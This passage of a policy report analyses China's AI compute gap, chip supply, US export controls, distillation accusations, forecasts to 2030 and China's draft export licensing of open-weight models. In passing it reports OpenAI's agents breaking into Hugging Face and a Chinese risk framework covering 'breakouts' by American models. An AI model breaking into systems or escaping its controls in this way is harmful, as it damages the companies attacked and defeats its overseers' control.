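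Money is also short, though chips seem to be the tighter limit. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in May, and Liang said that even all of it would not pay for a model of that size. But he also said his buyers would be doing very well if they spent 20 billion yuan this year, because chips are so hard to find. American companies have far more money. Caixin Global puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion, almost 40 times DeepSeek's funding round, though that compares a whole country with one company.

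### A twentyfold gap in years

To express the computing gap as time, suppose that the compute used for leading training runs grows fivefold a year. The time *t* it takes to grow twentyfold is then given by

5<sup>*t*</sup> = 20, so *t* = ln 20 / ln 5 = 3.00 / 1.61 ≈ 1.9 years.

A company with a twentieth of the leaders' compute therefore has as much as the leaders had about 22 months ago. The lag is longer if compute grows more slowly, at 2.2 years for fourfold annual growth and 2.7 years for threefold.

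The estimate of 1.9 years assumes that the leaked ratio is correct, that growth is steady, and that both sides use the same share of their chips for training. The last assumption is doubtful because an American company that serves many more customers has fewer chips left for training, which would make the gap smaller. Liang's figures for model size could make the gap larger, because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. A model ten times as large needs ten times the compute if it trains on the same data, but a hundred times if the data grows in proportion. The estimate could easily be wrong by a year in either direction.

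### Chips from Huawei and Nvidia

China's shortage of computing power begins with chip production. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Huawei's output would be equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power.

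This ratio also differs from China's share of American compute, because Nvidia sells to customers in many countries and Chinese companies own Nvidia chips too. Liang said nearly all of DeepSeek's next deliveries would come from Nvidia.

Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Nvidia's current B300 has almost seven times the Ascend's performance on paper. Liang is more optimistic. He says that four Ascend 950s can do the work of one GB300 and that Huawei is two years behind. He thinks software will stop being an obstacle within a year and that only Huawei's production capacity will hold China back. Epoch considers Huawei's software far less mature than Nvidia's, which would make the real gap wider than the difference in specifications. DeepSeek works closely with Huawei, so Liang knows the chips well but also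 has reason to praise them.

The scarcest component is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Epoch estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made HBM. About 510,000 will use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and the other 750,000 will use a slower type. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year.

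American export controls cause much of this, because they restrict sales of advanced chips and the machines for making them. Uren reports that when two American journalists, Lily Ottinger and Kai Williams, toured Chinese AI laboratories in May 2026, nearly every researcher they met made the same complaint about computing power. He concludes that the controls are "imperfect, but they're biting". The introduction to *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Fudan University scholar Cai Cuihong published by the Chinese news site Guancha, presents them as part of a campaign to hem in Chinese technology that began with sanctions on Huawei under the first Trump administration.

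### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips have been able to rent them in data centres abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule against this on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later (BIS, 2026).

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that this can also apply to chips already installed, if their owner later starts renting them to such a customer. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says companies that already provide more than the limit have 90 days to get a licence. That gives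 them until mid-February 2027. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 has about 16,000 units, so the limit is about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same number. DeepSeek's reported fleet is about 27 times that size, so nobody could train a leading model on 750 chips in a reasonable time.

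The limit applies to a single data centre or several linked ones, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 chips in each of ten unconnected centres. That would be of little use for one large training run, which needs fast connections between chips, but would work well for experiments or serving customers. Another exception covers commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies. An inspector may struggle to tell whether a rented chip is recommending videos or training a language model.

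The rule may also be vulnerable to a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was outside its export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it believed it needed the legislation. A data centre operator could cite both the earlier advice and the bureau's support for the bill if it challenged the rule in court.

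### Catching up with less

A Chinese company that is 1.9 years behind in compute has as much as the American leaders used 1.9 years ago. If its models are only seven months behind on tests, it must be matching the American models of seven months ago with much less compute than they used. The table shows how much less, assuming a twentyfold gap in compute and fivefold annual growth. The third column assumes that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, for everyone.

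| Lag on tests | Saving the follower needs | Saving from general progress | Saving left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12-fold | 1.4-fold | 8-fold |
| 7 months | 8-fold | 1.9-fold | 4-fold |
| 12 months | 4-fold | 3-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 18 months | 1.8-fold | 5.2-fold | None |

The gap is puzzling only if the shorter estimates are right, since a lag of 12 to 18 months, DeepSeek's estimate for itself, would leave almost nothing to explain.

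Some of the remaining saving comes from following the leader. A follower already knows that a result is possible and often roughly how to get it, so it can avoid paying for some of the experiments that failed. In the transcript, Liang says he would help even competitors such as Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot to reproduce DeepSeek's published work. Each Chinese laboratory can then skip experiments that another has already done.

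A shortage of chips also pushes companies to use compute efficiently. Liang says Chinese developers have become better at this than American ones because the Americans never had to learn. This is plausible, but American companies can read DeepSeek's papers and use the same techniques on far more chips.

### The distillation dispute

American officials and companies offer another explanation, that Chinese developers copy American models. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, saves much of the cost of producing good training examples. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder. Anthropic has also accused Chinese rivals of trying to replicate its systems' abilities. EFE's *Fundador de DeepSeek señala al acceso a computación como la mayor brecha* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent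 threatened sanctions if Washington concludes that Chinese companies distilled American models without permission.

The best evidence of large-scale distillation would be the American companies' records of who used their models and how. Uren treats it as established, but mainly because the companies keep complaining about it. Their accusation may still be true, even though they have a commercial interest in making it.

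The Decoder sees some support in Kimi K3's test results for the idea that Moonshot trained the model on answers from American models. K3 did very well at front-end coding and much worse at turning software flaws into attacks. One would expect this gap in a model trained that way, because American companies try to block requests for help with hacking, which leaves few good examples to copy. But Moonshot may simply have worked harder on coding, which more customers pay for.

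Liang's remarks, however, suggest that DeepSeek does not rely entirely on copying American models. According to The Low Down, he said that half of the company's core researchers were labelling data, and that a lack of high-quality examples was a main reason for its lag. DeepSeek would have little reason to assign its core researchers to this work if it could get everything it needed from an American model. But he was talking to investors and had no reason to mention copying.

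Washington has few good ways to respond. Putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, would also hurt the many American companies that build on their open models. After Bessent said such listings were "on the table", a coalition of 76 technology companies published a letter supporting open-weight models. Uren prefers a bill that would let American developers share information about distillation without breaking antitrust law, so they could block it sooner.

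Such a law would also test the accusation that Chinese companies keep up by distilling American models. If the Chinese lag grew after American companies blocked the practice, distillation was probably a major reason the lag had been small, but if the lag barely changed, other factors explain it.

### What the tests leave out

The lag may also be longer than the tests show. Developers choose which results to publish, as DeepSeek did with V4, and they improve their models on the benchmarks that customers watch. If the true lag is closer to 12 months than seven, there is little left for distillation to explain, given the figures in the table.

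Outside testers can also compare only the models they can access, and developers in both countries have unreleased ones. Suppose an American company tests a finished model for three months before release and a Chinese company tests its model for one month. If the Chinese model is released six months after the American one, it was finished eight months after it. The eight-month lag is the right one for comparing what the two countries' laboratories can do, but the six-month lag is the relevant one for when people can download a dangerous model.

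## Where is Chinese AI development likely to go by 2030?

Chinese models are several months behind American ones. That gap will probably stay about the same for the next year or two, because Chinese companies can still learn from American models and train on American chips. By 2030 it could be wider, closed or unchanged, depending largely on whether AI systems take over AI research and how quickly Huawei and its suppliers improve. The Chinese government's plans are mostly about getting AI into use throughout the economy.

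### What the 90 per cent target counts

The State Council (2025) laid out the AI Plus initiative in August 2025, covering science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its best-known targets are for the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

The devices include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home equipment and wearables. But the State Council does not define the rate. If it means the share of people who own such a device, ordinary phone upgrades would bring China most of the way to the target, and someone who never opened the assistant on a new phone would still count. A target for the share of companies that have handed work to agents would be much harder to meet. Baidu claims that 81 per cent of Chinese companies already use agents in core production and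 management, according to OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*. However, Baidu sells AI services, and a company could count as using agents after a single trial.

The vagueness may be deliberate. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, treats the percentages as signals to Party officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. Sector plans are easier to check. The manufacturing plan, translated by CSET, sets targets of 1,000 high-level industrial agents, 100 datasets and 500 typical uses. These targets still count things produced, and Arcesati suggests that output per worker would be a better measure of success.

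China may not be ahead in adoption, although many foreign observers assume it is. A November 2026 essay in the American journal Foreign Affairs argues that the United States leads, according to Minval Politika's Russian-language summary, *Foreign Affairs*. American companies use cloud services more than twice as often as Chinese ones, and the American market for business software is about ten times as large. Small Chinese hospitals that tried DeepSeek's model found they lacked systems to collect the data it needed. Many rural hospitals still keep patient records on paper. China could therefore reach 90 per cent adoption on devices with little change in how its hospitals work.

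### Money, power and robots

China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's English translation, promises high-performance AI chips, more computing centres and feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. It also calls for a system to manage AI risks over the whole life cycle, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Its research priorities include interpretability, the study of why a model produces the output it does, which could help to detect deceptive models. The plan gives no funding figure for interpretability research.

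Chips are a higher funding priority. The planners call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in semiconductors and other key technologies. Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report of up to 500 billion yuan (about €60 billion) in additional chip subsidies. But Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* notes that the documents from the March session contain no explicit call for massive new subsidy programmes.

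Chinese companies are also spending more, from a low base. In 2025 the four largest American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI and their Chinese counterparts less than $40 billion, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). ByteDance is now raising its capital spending to as much as $70 billion, OhmyNews reports. That is far more than the Chinese companies together invested in AI in 2025, but only a fifth of the American total.

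China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this is not the decisive advantage many people think it is, because Chinese industry uses almost two-thirds of the power and electricity cannot replace missing chips. Cheap power does make inefficient chips more affordable to run.

Robotics has a similar bottleneck. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, counted more than 200 robotics firms at July's World AI Conference, where participants expected failures and mergers within one to two years. Unitree, one of the best-known firms, made between 5,000 and 10,000 full humanoids in 2025 and did about 80 per cent of its assembly work by hand. China has an advantage in hardware and supply chains, but its robots' software and training are weaker and depend on scarce computing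 power.

### What the companies are trying to build

Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI that is "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Their account does not distinguish between companies, so it is only a rough guide to any one developer.

DeepSeek has the clearest ambition. It plans to build models that handle images and other media as well as text, because it thinks AGI requires this. It is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, so it may be under less pressure than its rivals to choose profitable products.

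Zhipu and Moonshot have to satisfy customers and investors. Zhipu's Tang Jie, who has been cautious about recursive self-improvement, has questioned whether the gap with American models is narrowing. Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, thinks Moonshot would probably keep training its flagship models on Nvidia chips if it could get them. This suggests that Moonshot puts performance ahead of self-reliance.

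In September 2026 Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, intended for longer and more complex tasks, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion. The number sounds out of reach for a country short of chips, but large models now use only a small part of themselves at a time. Training compute is roughly

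6 × active parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the fragments of words in the training data. If 2 per cent of a 10-trillion-parameter model is active, that is 200 billion parameters. On 60 trillion tokens, training takes 6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (6 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. DeepSeek's reported fleet of 20,000 chips could do that in about 70 days. A model with 800 billion active parameters, the size Liang Wenfeng attributes to the largest American ones, would take four times as long on the same data.

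The 2 per cent and the 60 trillion tokens are assumptions, but they show why the headline parameter count is a poor measure of ambition. Running such a model is a separate problem, because all its parameters have to be in memory, including the idle ones. At one byte each, 10 trillion parameters would fill the memory of 125 Nvidia H100s.

### Is the state racing to AGI?

American politicians often assume Beijing is racing to build AGI first. The White House's AI plan is titled "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, argued that with a lead of six to nine months, "every month counts".

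Many specialists on China disagree. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a US House committee in April that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that the Five-Year Plan prioritizes broad use of AI. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, adds that officials want to be able to monitor and steer that use. According to Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, Beijing wants cheap systems that other countries will adopt, and believes the country with the strongest model may not be the dominant power.

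Both sides can cite the Five-Year Plan. In it, the planners promise to explore "pathways towards general AI", which Trivium China calls the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Trivium reads "explore" as a sign that Beijing is not convinced that ever larger models are the only route to AGI. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that the subject gets less than half a sentence in 140 pages, and infers that the planners do not understand its importance. The post overlooks a second mention, in the passage on brain science, of a goal to build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". Still, the plan has only these two short passages on general AI, compared with a whole chapter on putting AI to use.

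Commercial interests help explain why the story of an AI race with China is so popular in America. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI cited the Chinese threat when pressing for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won lucrative contracts. Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* (2026) argues that the story has helped Silicon Valley resist regulation. Neither point proves the story false. Beijing also benefits from presenting itself as the power that wants to share AI rather than win a race.

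The main uncertainty is what China would do with more chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that China focuses on goals other than AGI partly because of policy and partly because of constraints on its industry. If the constraints matter more than policy, a better supply of chips would make China look much more like the United States. Triolo thinks the government will probably help allocate new production capacity at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. A state racing to AGI would direct most of that capacity to one or two laboratories, but China's chips are currently spread so thinly that Liang complains about it.

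On this evidence, the state mainly wants AI to be widely used, while several Chinese companies pursue AGI with its approval. This is only mildly reassuring for safety, because bringing AI into every factory would require much the same large models and computing clusters as building AGI.

### A steady lag

Chinese models would stay several months behind if American companies kept advancing and Chinese companies kept learning from them. The record supports this. Qian points out that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models months behind, regardless of the headlines. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at about six and a half months, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power.

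However, the steady lag depends partly on American chips. Graylin reports that Chinese companies still train their frontier models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they access through partners abroad. Washington's November 2026 rule on renting chips targets this access. If the lag is about the same at the end of 2027, Chinese companies will have found other chips or ways around the rule.

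Two signs would confirm that China's lag behind the United States is steady. Chinese models would show each new ability four to nine months after American models do, in tests run by outsiders, and the gap on Epoch AI's capability index would stay near eight points.

A steady lag behind American models has one large advantage for safety inside China. Dangerous abilities appear in the American models first, so Chinese officials can see what went wrong and prepare. The standards committee TC260 did this in September, when it added breakouts by American models to its risk framework. But a half-year lag gives regulators little time to respond, since they have allowed 18 months just to draft the mandatory standard on agents.

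Companies would still have strong reasons to release models quickly. Text chatbots earn little in China, and its six leading AI companies together take in about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. If a company is six months behind and spends two more months on testing, it launches eight months behind. Several people at Chinese laboratories told Graylin that American chip controls harm safety by leaving them less computing power for tests. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and testing a model usually takes far less computing power than training it. But a company short of chips will be tempted to cut work that customers don't notice, including safety tests.

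### A widening gap

The gap could widen if AI agents did most AI research. A laboratory's progress now depends partly on how many good researchers it employs, and China has plenty of talent. If agents did the work, the number of researchers would depend on how many chips were available to run them. At today's chip ratio, the United States could run about 16 AI researchers for every one in China.

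American companies would also start with other advantages. Qian writes that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025 and that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. Chinese laboratories are also weaker in post-training, where developers refine a model with specialised data and practice tasks. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected this stage to use 55 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5 per cent in early 2024. Chinese suppliers of the necessary data are only getting started.

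The gap might not widen for long. AI researchers still have to run experiments, which take time and chips, so 16 times as many researchers would not make progress 16 times as fast. Chinese companies can also study whatever the Americans release, and Tencent already claims to have an early self-improvement loop of its own.

A lag measured in months can also hide a widening gap in ability. The table assumes that Chinese models start seven months behind and keep their present pace, while American progress doubles in speed for a year. It measures ability in months of progress at today's pace.

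| | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| American models | 0 | 24 |
| Chinese models | −7 | 5 |
| Gap in ability | 7 | 19 |
| Time since American models were at the Chinese level | 7 months | 9.5 months |

On Epoch's index, the gap in ability would nearly triple, from about 8 points to 22. The lag in time would grow by only two and a half months, because American developers passed the Chinese level so quickly. The index is therefore a better sign to watch than the time lag, along with how long American companies use new models internally before releasing them.

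Dangerous abilities would then appear in America well before they reached China, possibly inside a company that had not announced them. Chinese models would also keep getting more dangerous. Moonshot's limit on hacking ability, which is tied to the frontier, would loosen as American models improved. Companies might test less, reasoning that stronger models were already in use elsewhere. State security officials, who already fear American hacking models, would have a strong argument for a national crash programme, which would press developers even harder to hurry.

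### Convergence

To catch up, China needs more and better domestic chips, or ways to get much more out of the chips it has. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told DigiChina that American export controls are pushing Chinese planners towards using computing power efficiently.

Huawei is trying to make up for weaker chips by connecting very large numbers of them. In July it showed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links up to 8,192 Ascend 950 processors so that they work almost like a single computer. Triolo thinks it could be a "game changer" once leading developers have tested it, although he expects state-backed cloud companies and telecom operators to use it first. Zhipu has already trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei's chips. Graylin is more cautious because such a system helps with training but does much less to cut the cost of serving customers.

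The timetable for Chinese chips is the main reason to doubt convergence by 2030. Graylin cites congressional projections that China will make a chip equal to Nvidia's H200 in 2028. Nvidia began shipping the H200 in 2024, so China would be four years behind on individual chips. His Chinese contacts think domestic machines for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which print the finest circuits, are about five years away. That would be 2031, after the Five-Year Plan ends.

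Narrowing the compute gap would also be difficult. If American compute grows fivefold a year, a 16-fold gap is equivalent to about 1.7 years of growth. To halve that lag by 2030, China would have to reduce the gap to fourfold by expanding its own compute about sevenfold a year for four years. This would be easier if American spending slowed, or if China found a training method that worked well on modest hardware and American companies were slow to copy it.

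The clearest sign of convergence would be Moonshot or Alibaba training a flagship model from scratch on Huawei chips. Triolo expects them to move smaller jobs first, and to switch fully only if the Huawei system proves reliable or Nvidia chips become too hard to get. After the November rule, a switch could also signal desperation, so the model's results would matter more than the announcement. Another sign would be Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory in most of Huawei's chips.

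Convergence would give Chinese developers more computing power for testing. They would also lose advance warning of some dangerous abilities, which would appear first in Chinese models. Chinese evaluators would have to find these abilities before release, without American incidents or test results to learn from. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has much of the skill this requires, but Triolo finds little public evidence that it has the legal authority to demand access to companies' unreleased models. Companies could also face more pressure to release, since a company that can take the lead has more to gain from launching a month early.

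### How good are the forecasts?

Forecasters have predicted the direction of Chinese AI better than its speed. Chinese models are still about half a year behind the leading American ones, almost two years after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and many commentators concluded that China had caught up.

In January 2026, a year after R1, Tang suggested that the gap might not have narrowed. He was roughly right for general ability but too pessimistic for hacking, where the UK AI Security Institute's tests showed Chinese models catching up.

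Arcesati predicted before March 2026 that the Five-Year Plan would "double down" on self-reliance and direct massive support to chips. The adopted text does double down on self-reliance, but planners have not yet publicly committed the money that massive support for chips would require.

In July 2026 Triolo expected more Huawei systems in China and better access to Nvidia chips abroad by the end of the year. Washington's November rule was designed to prevent that access. It is too early to judge his Huawei forecast, because the full Atlas 950 was not due until the fourth quarter. His mistake about Nvidia access is a warning about any forecast for 2030, because American policy can change faster than Chinese factories can.

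Two predictions will be easy to check. DeepSeek hopes to cut its lag to between three and six months, and 80,000 Hours reports that China is expected to have a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos "within months".

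## Will China keep publishing the weights of its best models?

Chinese companies will probably keep publishing the weights of most of their models while those models trail American ones. They are less certain to do so for their best models. In October 2026 the government proposed export licences for large models, and in December DeepSeek reserved the right to withhold the weights of its most capable models.

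### Why companies and officials like open weights

Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed its managers' minds. Cheung and Wang quote Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, who said the company realised it could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money by running it for customers. He also said Zhipu had to be open to enter the American market, because people there would not accept a Chinese company's API (the online connection through which other programs use a model). A customer with the weights can run the model on its own servers without sending data to China.

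The chip shortage is another reason for Chinese companies to publish weights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that a company short of chips struggles to serve its users and train its next model at the same time. If outsiders run the model, they supply the chips. Wu Yanjun (2025) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences describes DeepSeek's approach as using software to make up for hardware.

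Chinese chipmakers also benefit from published weights. Huawei's engineers can tune their chips and software to a published model without waiting for its developer's help. According to Graylin and colleagues, Chinese laboratories now spend engineering time adapting models to domestic chips, and Huawei's tuning saves them some of that time.

Open weights are useful to the state because ministries, banks and the army can run a model offline and train it further on classified data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. Gu Lingyun of Peking University calls open weights digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty. But these uses only require having the weights inside China, and the government could get the same benefit by having companies hand them over privately.

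The argument for publishing the weights worldwide is that it gives China influence. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese government partly funded Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it came out in March 2026. Its configuration files revealed that it was built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards and governance norms too.

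Zhang may be too optimistic. Rakuten can keep using its copy of DeepSeek V3 without anything more from China. Beijing's leverage comes mainly from the next model, which Rakuten will also want.

Not every Chinese company is committed to open weights. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Chinese media reported in January 2026 that Alibaba's engineers wanted to publish everything, while managers cared more about income from the API. Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed, which Webster thinks was probably for business reasons, but returned to open weights for its largest Qwen 3.8 models. Like Moonshot, it now seeks a share of the revenue when other companies sell access to these models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says that it is uncertain whether such business models will last and that continued state support is not guaranteed.

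### Hugging Face's defence

The best recent example in favour of openness is from July 2026, when the American company Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a break-in by OpenAI's agents.

A company in this position can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so records of the attack, which may contain passwords and customer data, stay in-house. An outside provider's filters also can't block the work by misclassifying an analysis of malicious code as an attempt to write it.

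However, attackers can download GLM-5.2 too, and when it came out it was the best open-weight model at hacking. Unlike a small hospital, Hugging Face also has engineers who know how to run a large model in an emergency. Closed models can help defenders as well. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model only to organisations it trusted, so that they could find and fix their own weaknesses. That kept the model away from most criminals, but it also left Anthropic to decide who deserved protection, and few Chinese companies could expect to be chosen.

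### The Chinese case for limits

Gu values open weights for sovereignty, but warned at a May 2026 meeting held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property tribunal that nobody can recall them once released. After people modify the files and pass them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can trace them. DeepSeek found in research published in *Nature* in 2025 that open models are particularly vulnerable to attacks, according to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025).

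Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers at the same meeting:

- Companies would file basic and general-purpose open-source technology with a regulator.
- Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
- Core technology that affects national security would in principle stay closed, or be opened only within strict limits.

The scholar Huang Li proposes a negative list that would bar a company from publishing a model's weights if people could use them to work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Any good coding model can find some vulnerabilities, so a strict reading of the second condition would end open releases of leading models, including the one that Hugging Face used.

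Chen's tiers depend on how important a technology is to the state, so a harmless but valuable model might stay closed, and a dangerous one that nobody considered strategic might be published after a simple filing. Huang's list is based on what a model could help someone do. The international report *Beyond the Binary* (2026) is closer to Huang. It proposes tiers, as Chen does, but recommends opening a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be reduced effectively.

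A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of today's largest models changes little. The engineer argued that few people have the computing power to run them on a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which has enough, already has better models. This is a fair point about China's national security, but a criminal group could rent enough chips to attack a foreign hospital.

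Webster considers what might change Beijing's mind. He doubts it would be dissidents, because the authorities already watch the platforms through which anyone could reach a large audience. A cyberattack traced to a Chinese model, or a demonstration that one could help create a pathogen, seems more likely. Officials may also be counting on the lag behind American models to give them time to stop a dangerous release. Concordia AI took up the same balance of risks and benefits in its September 2026 analysis, *China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?*

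Xi has avoided choosing between encouraging open models and restricting them. In his July speech he called the moment a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), but he also asked for stronger awareness of risk. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that the commerce ministry was discussing limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu.

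### Announcement No. 48

The result was Announcement No. 48, which the commerce and science ministries issued on 16 October 2026. It proposes 40 additions to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Twenty-three of the additions concern AI. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six AI items that nobody could export and 17 that would need a licence.

The prohibited items include AI that generates malicious code and adapts it to evade detection, if the AI meets certain performance thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also include models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law, and high-performance agents for use in critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

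The restricted items include chip designs, technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, and AI that helps find software flaws. They also include the core technology (weights, source code, architecture and training methods) of any model that reaches 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, two trillion parameters or a place in the global top ten.

Two provisions protect open models. Technology that is already public, through open-source release or academic papers, is exempt, and companies that want to open-source restricted technology would get an automatic licence. The ministry described the automatic licence as *jibao jichu* (即报即出), roughly "report it and export it", in answers to journalists published by IT Home.

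Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad would count as exporting it, but selling access through an API, an app or a website would not. A Chinese company that installed the model on its own servers abroad could use an automatic licence.

### Two models under the draft

Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July and uploaded the weights on 27 July. The second model in the table is a hypothetical successor with five trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active at a time, trained on 60 trillion tokens. Training it would take about 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 6 × 10<sup>13</sup> = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

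| | Kimi K3 | Imaginary successor |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Below | Below, at about a third of the threshold |
| Two trillion parameters | Above, at 2.8 trillion | Above, at 5 trillion |
| Global top ten | Yes in July, when it led in front-end coding | Probably, if Moonshot puts it online before publishing the weights |
| Weights already public | Yes | No |
| What Moonshot would need in order to publish the weights | Nothing, as they are already out | An automatic licence |

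The compute threshold covers neither model. In October, according to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model was thought to have passed it, and the largest had used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The parameter threshold matters more for now. ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models above it, including K3 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. A developer could stay below it by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, but the ranking might still cover that model.

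K3's exemption covers only what Moonshot has published. Moonshot would need a licence to give a foreign partner K3's unpublished training code, because K3 is above the parameter threshold.

The exemption is circular for the successor, because its weights would be exempt once they were public, but publishing them is the export that needs a licence. It is unclear whether Moonshot could avoid the problem by first publishing them on a website in China, where foreigners could download them too.

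### What the draft leaves open

The top-ten rule is the vaguest. The ministries don't name a leaderboard, and the ranking can be for overall performance, a special skill, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or "other" qualities. A small, cheap model could be covered because it is popular. A model could even become subject to export controls because it ranks among the ten safest in the world, which is odd because the ministry justifies the measure on safety grounds.

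The rank that counts is the one a model holds when it is exported, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). A model that nobody outside the company has used has no rank. But K3 led a coding leaderboard within a day of its release, ten days before Moonshot uploaded the weights. Publishing the weights on the first day might therefore avoid this threshold, but the company would lose the chance to watch for misuse before the release becomes permanent.

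The draft could also restrict software that supports a model. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, which makes models run more efficiently. Colville points out that the draft covers methods of speeding up a leading model, and that DeepInfer supports V4.1 Flash, then the most used model on the marketplace OpenRouter. If officials accept OpenRouter's ranking as evidence that V4.1 Flash is a leading model, DeepInfer could count as restricted technology.

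The most important uncertainty for open weights is whether a model's hacking ability could make it prohibited technology. Automatic licences apply only to restricted technology, so a prohibited model could not be published at all. A leading general-purpose model can both find software flaws, which would require a licence, and write code to exploit them, which might be prohibited. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest that it may matter whether a system is designed specifically or mainly for sensitive targets. On that reading, a general model such as K3 would not be banned. If officials looked only at what a model can do, the ban could one day stop the release of an ordinary flagship model.

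### Registration before the rules

The duty to register is already in force, including for exports that were under way on 16 October. It applies when a company transfers ownership abroad, licenses technology for use abroad or comes under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases.

The registration rules do not mention publishing weights by name. But Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example of what companies must register, and DeepSeek publishes most of its models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone, including people abroad, use them. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases. A careful company would register. The issue arose almost at once because Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, released that month, is above the parameter threshold.

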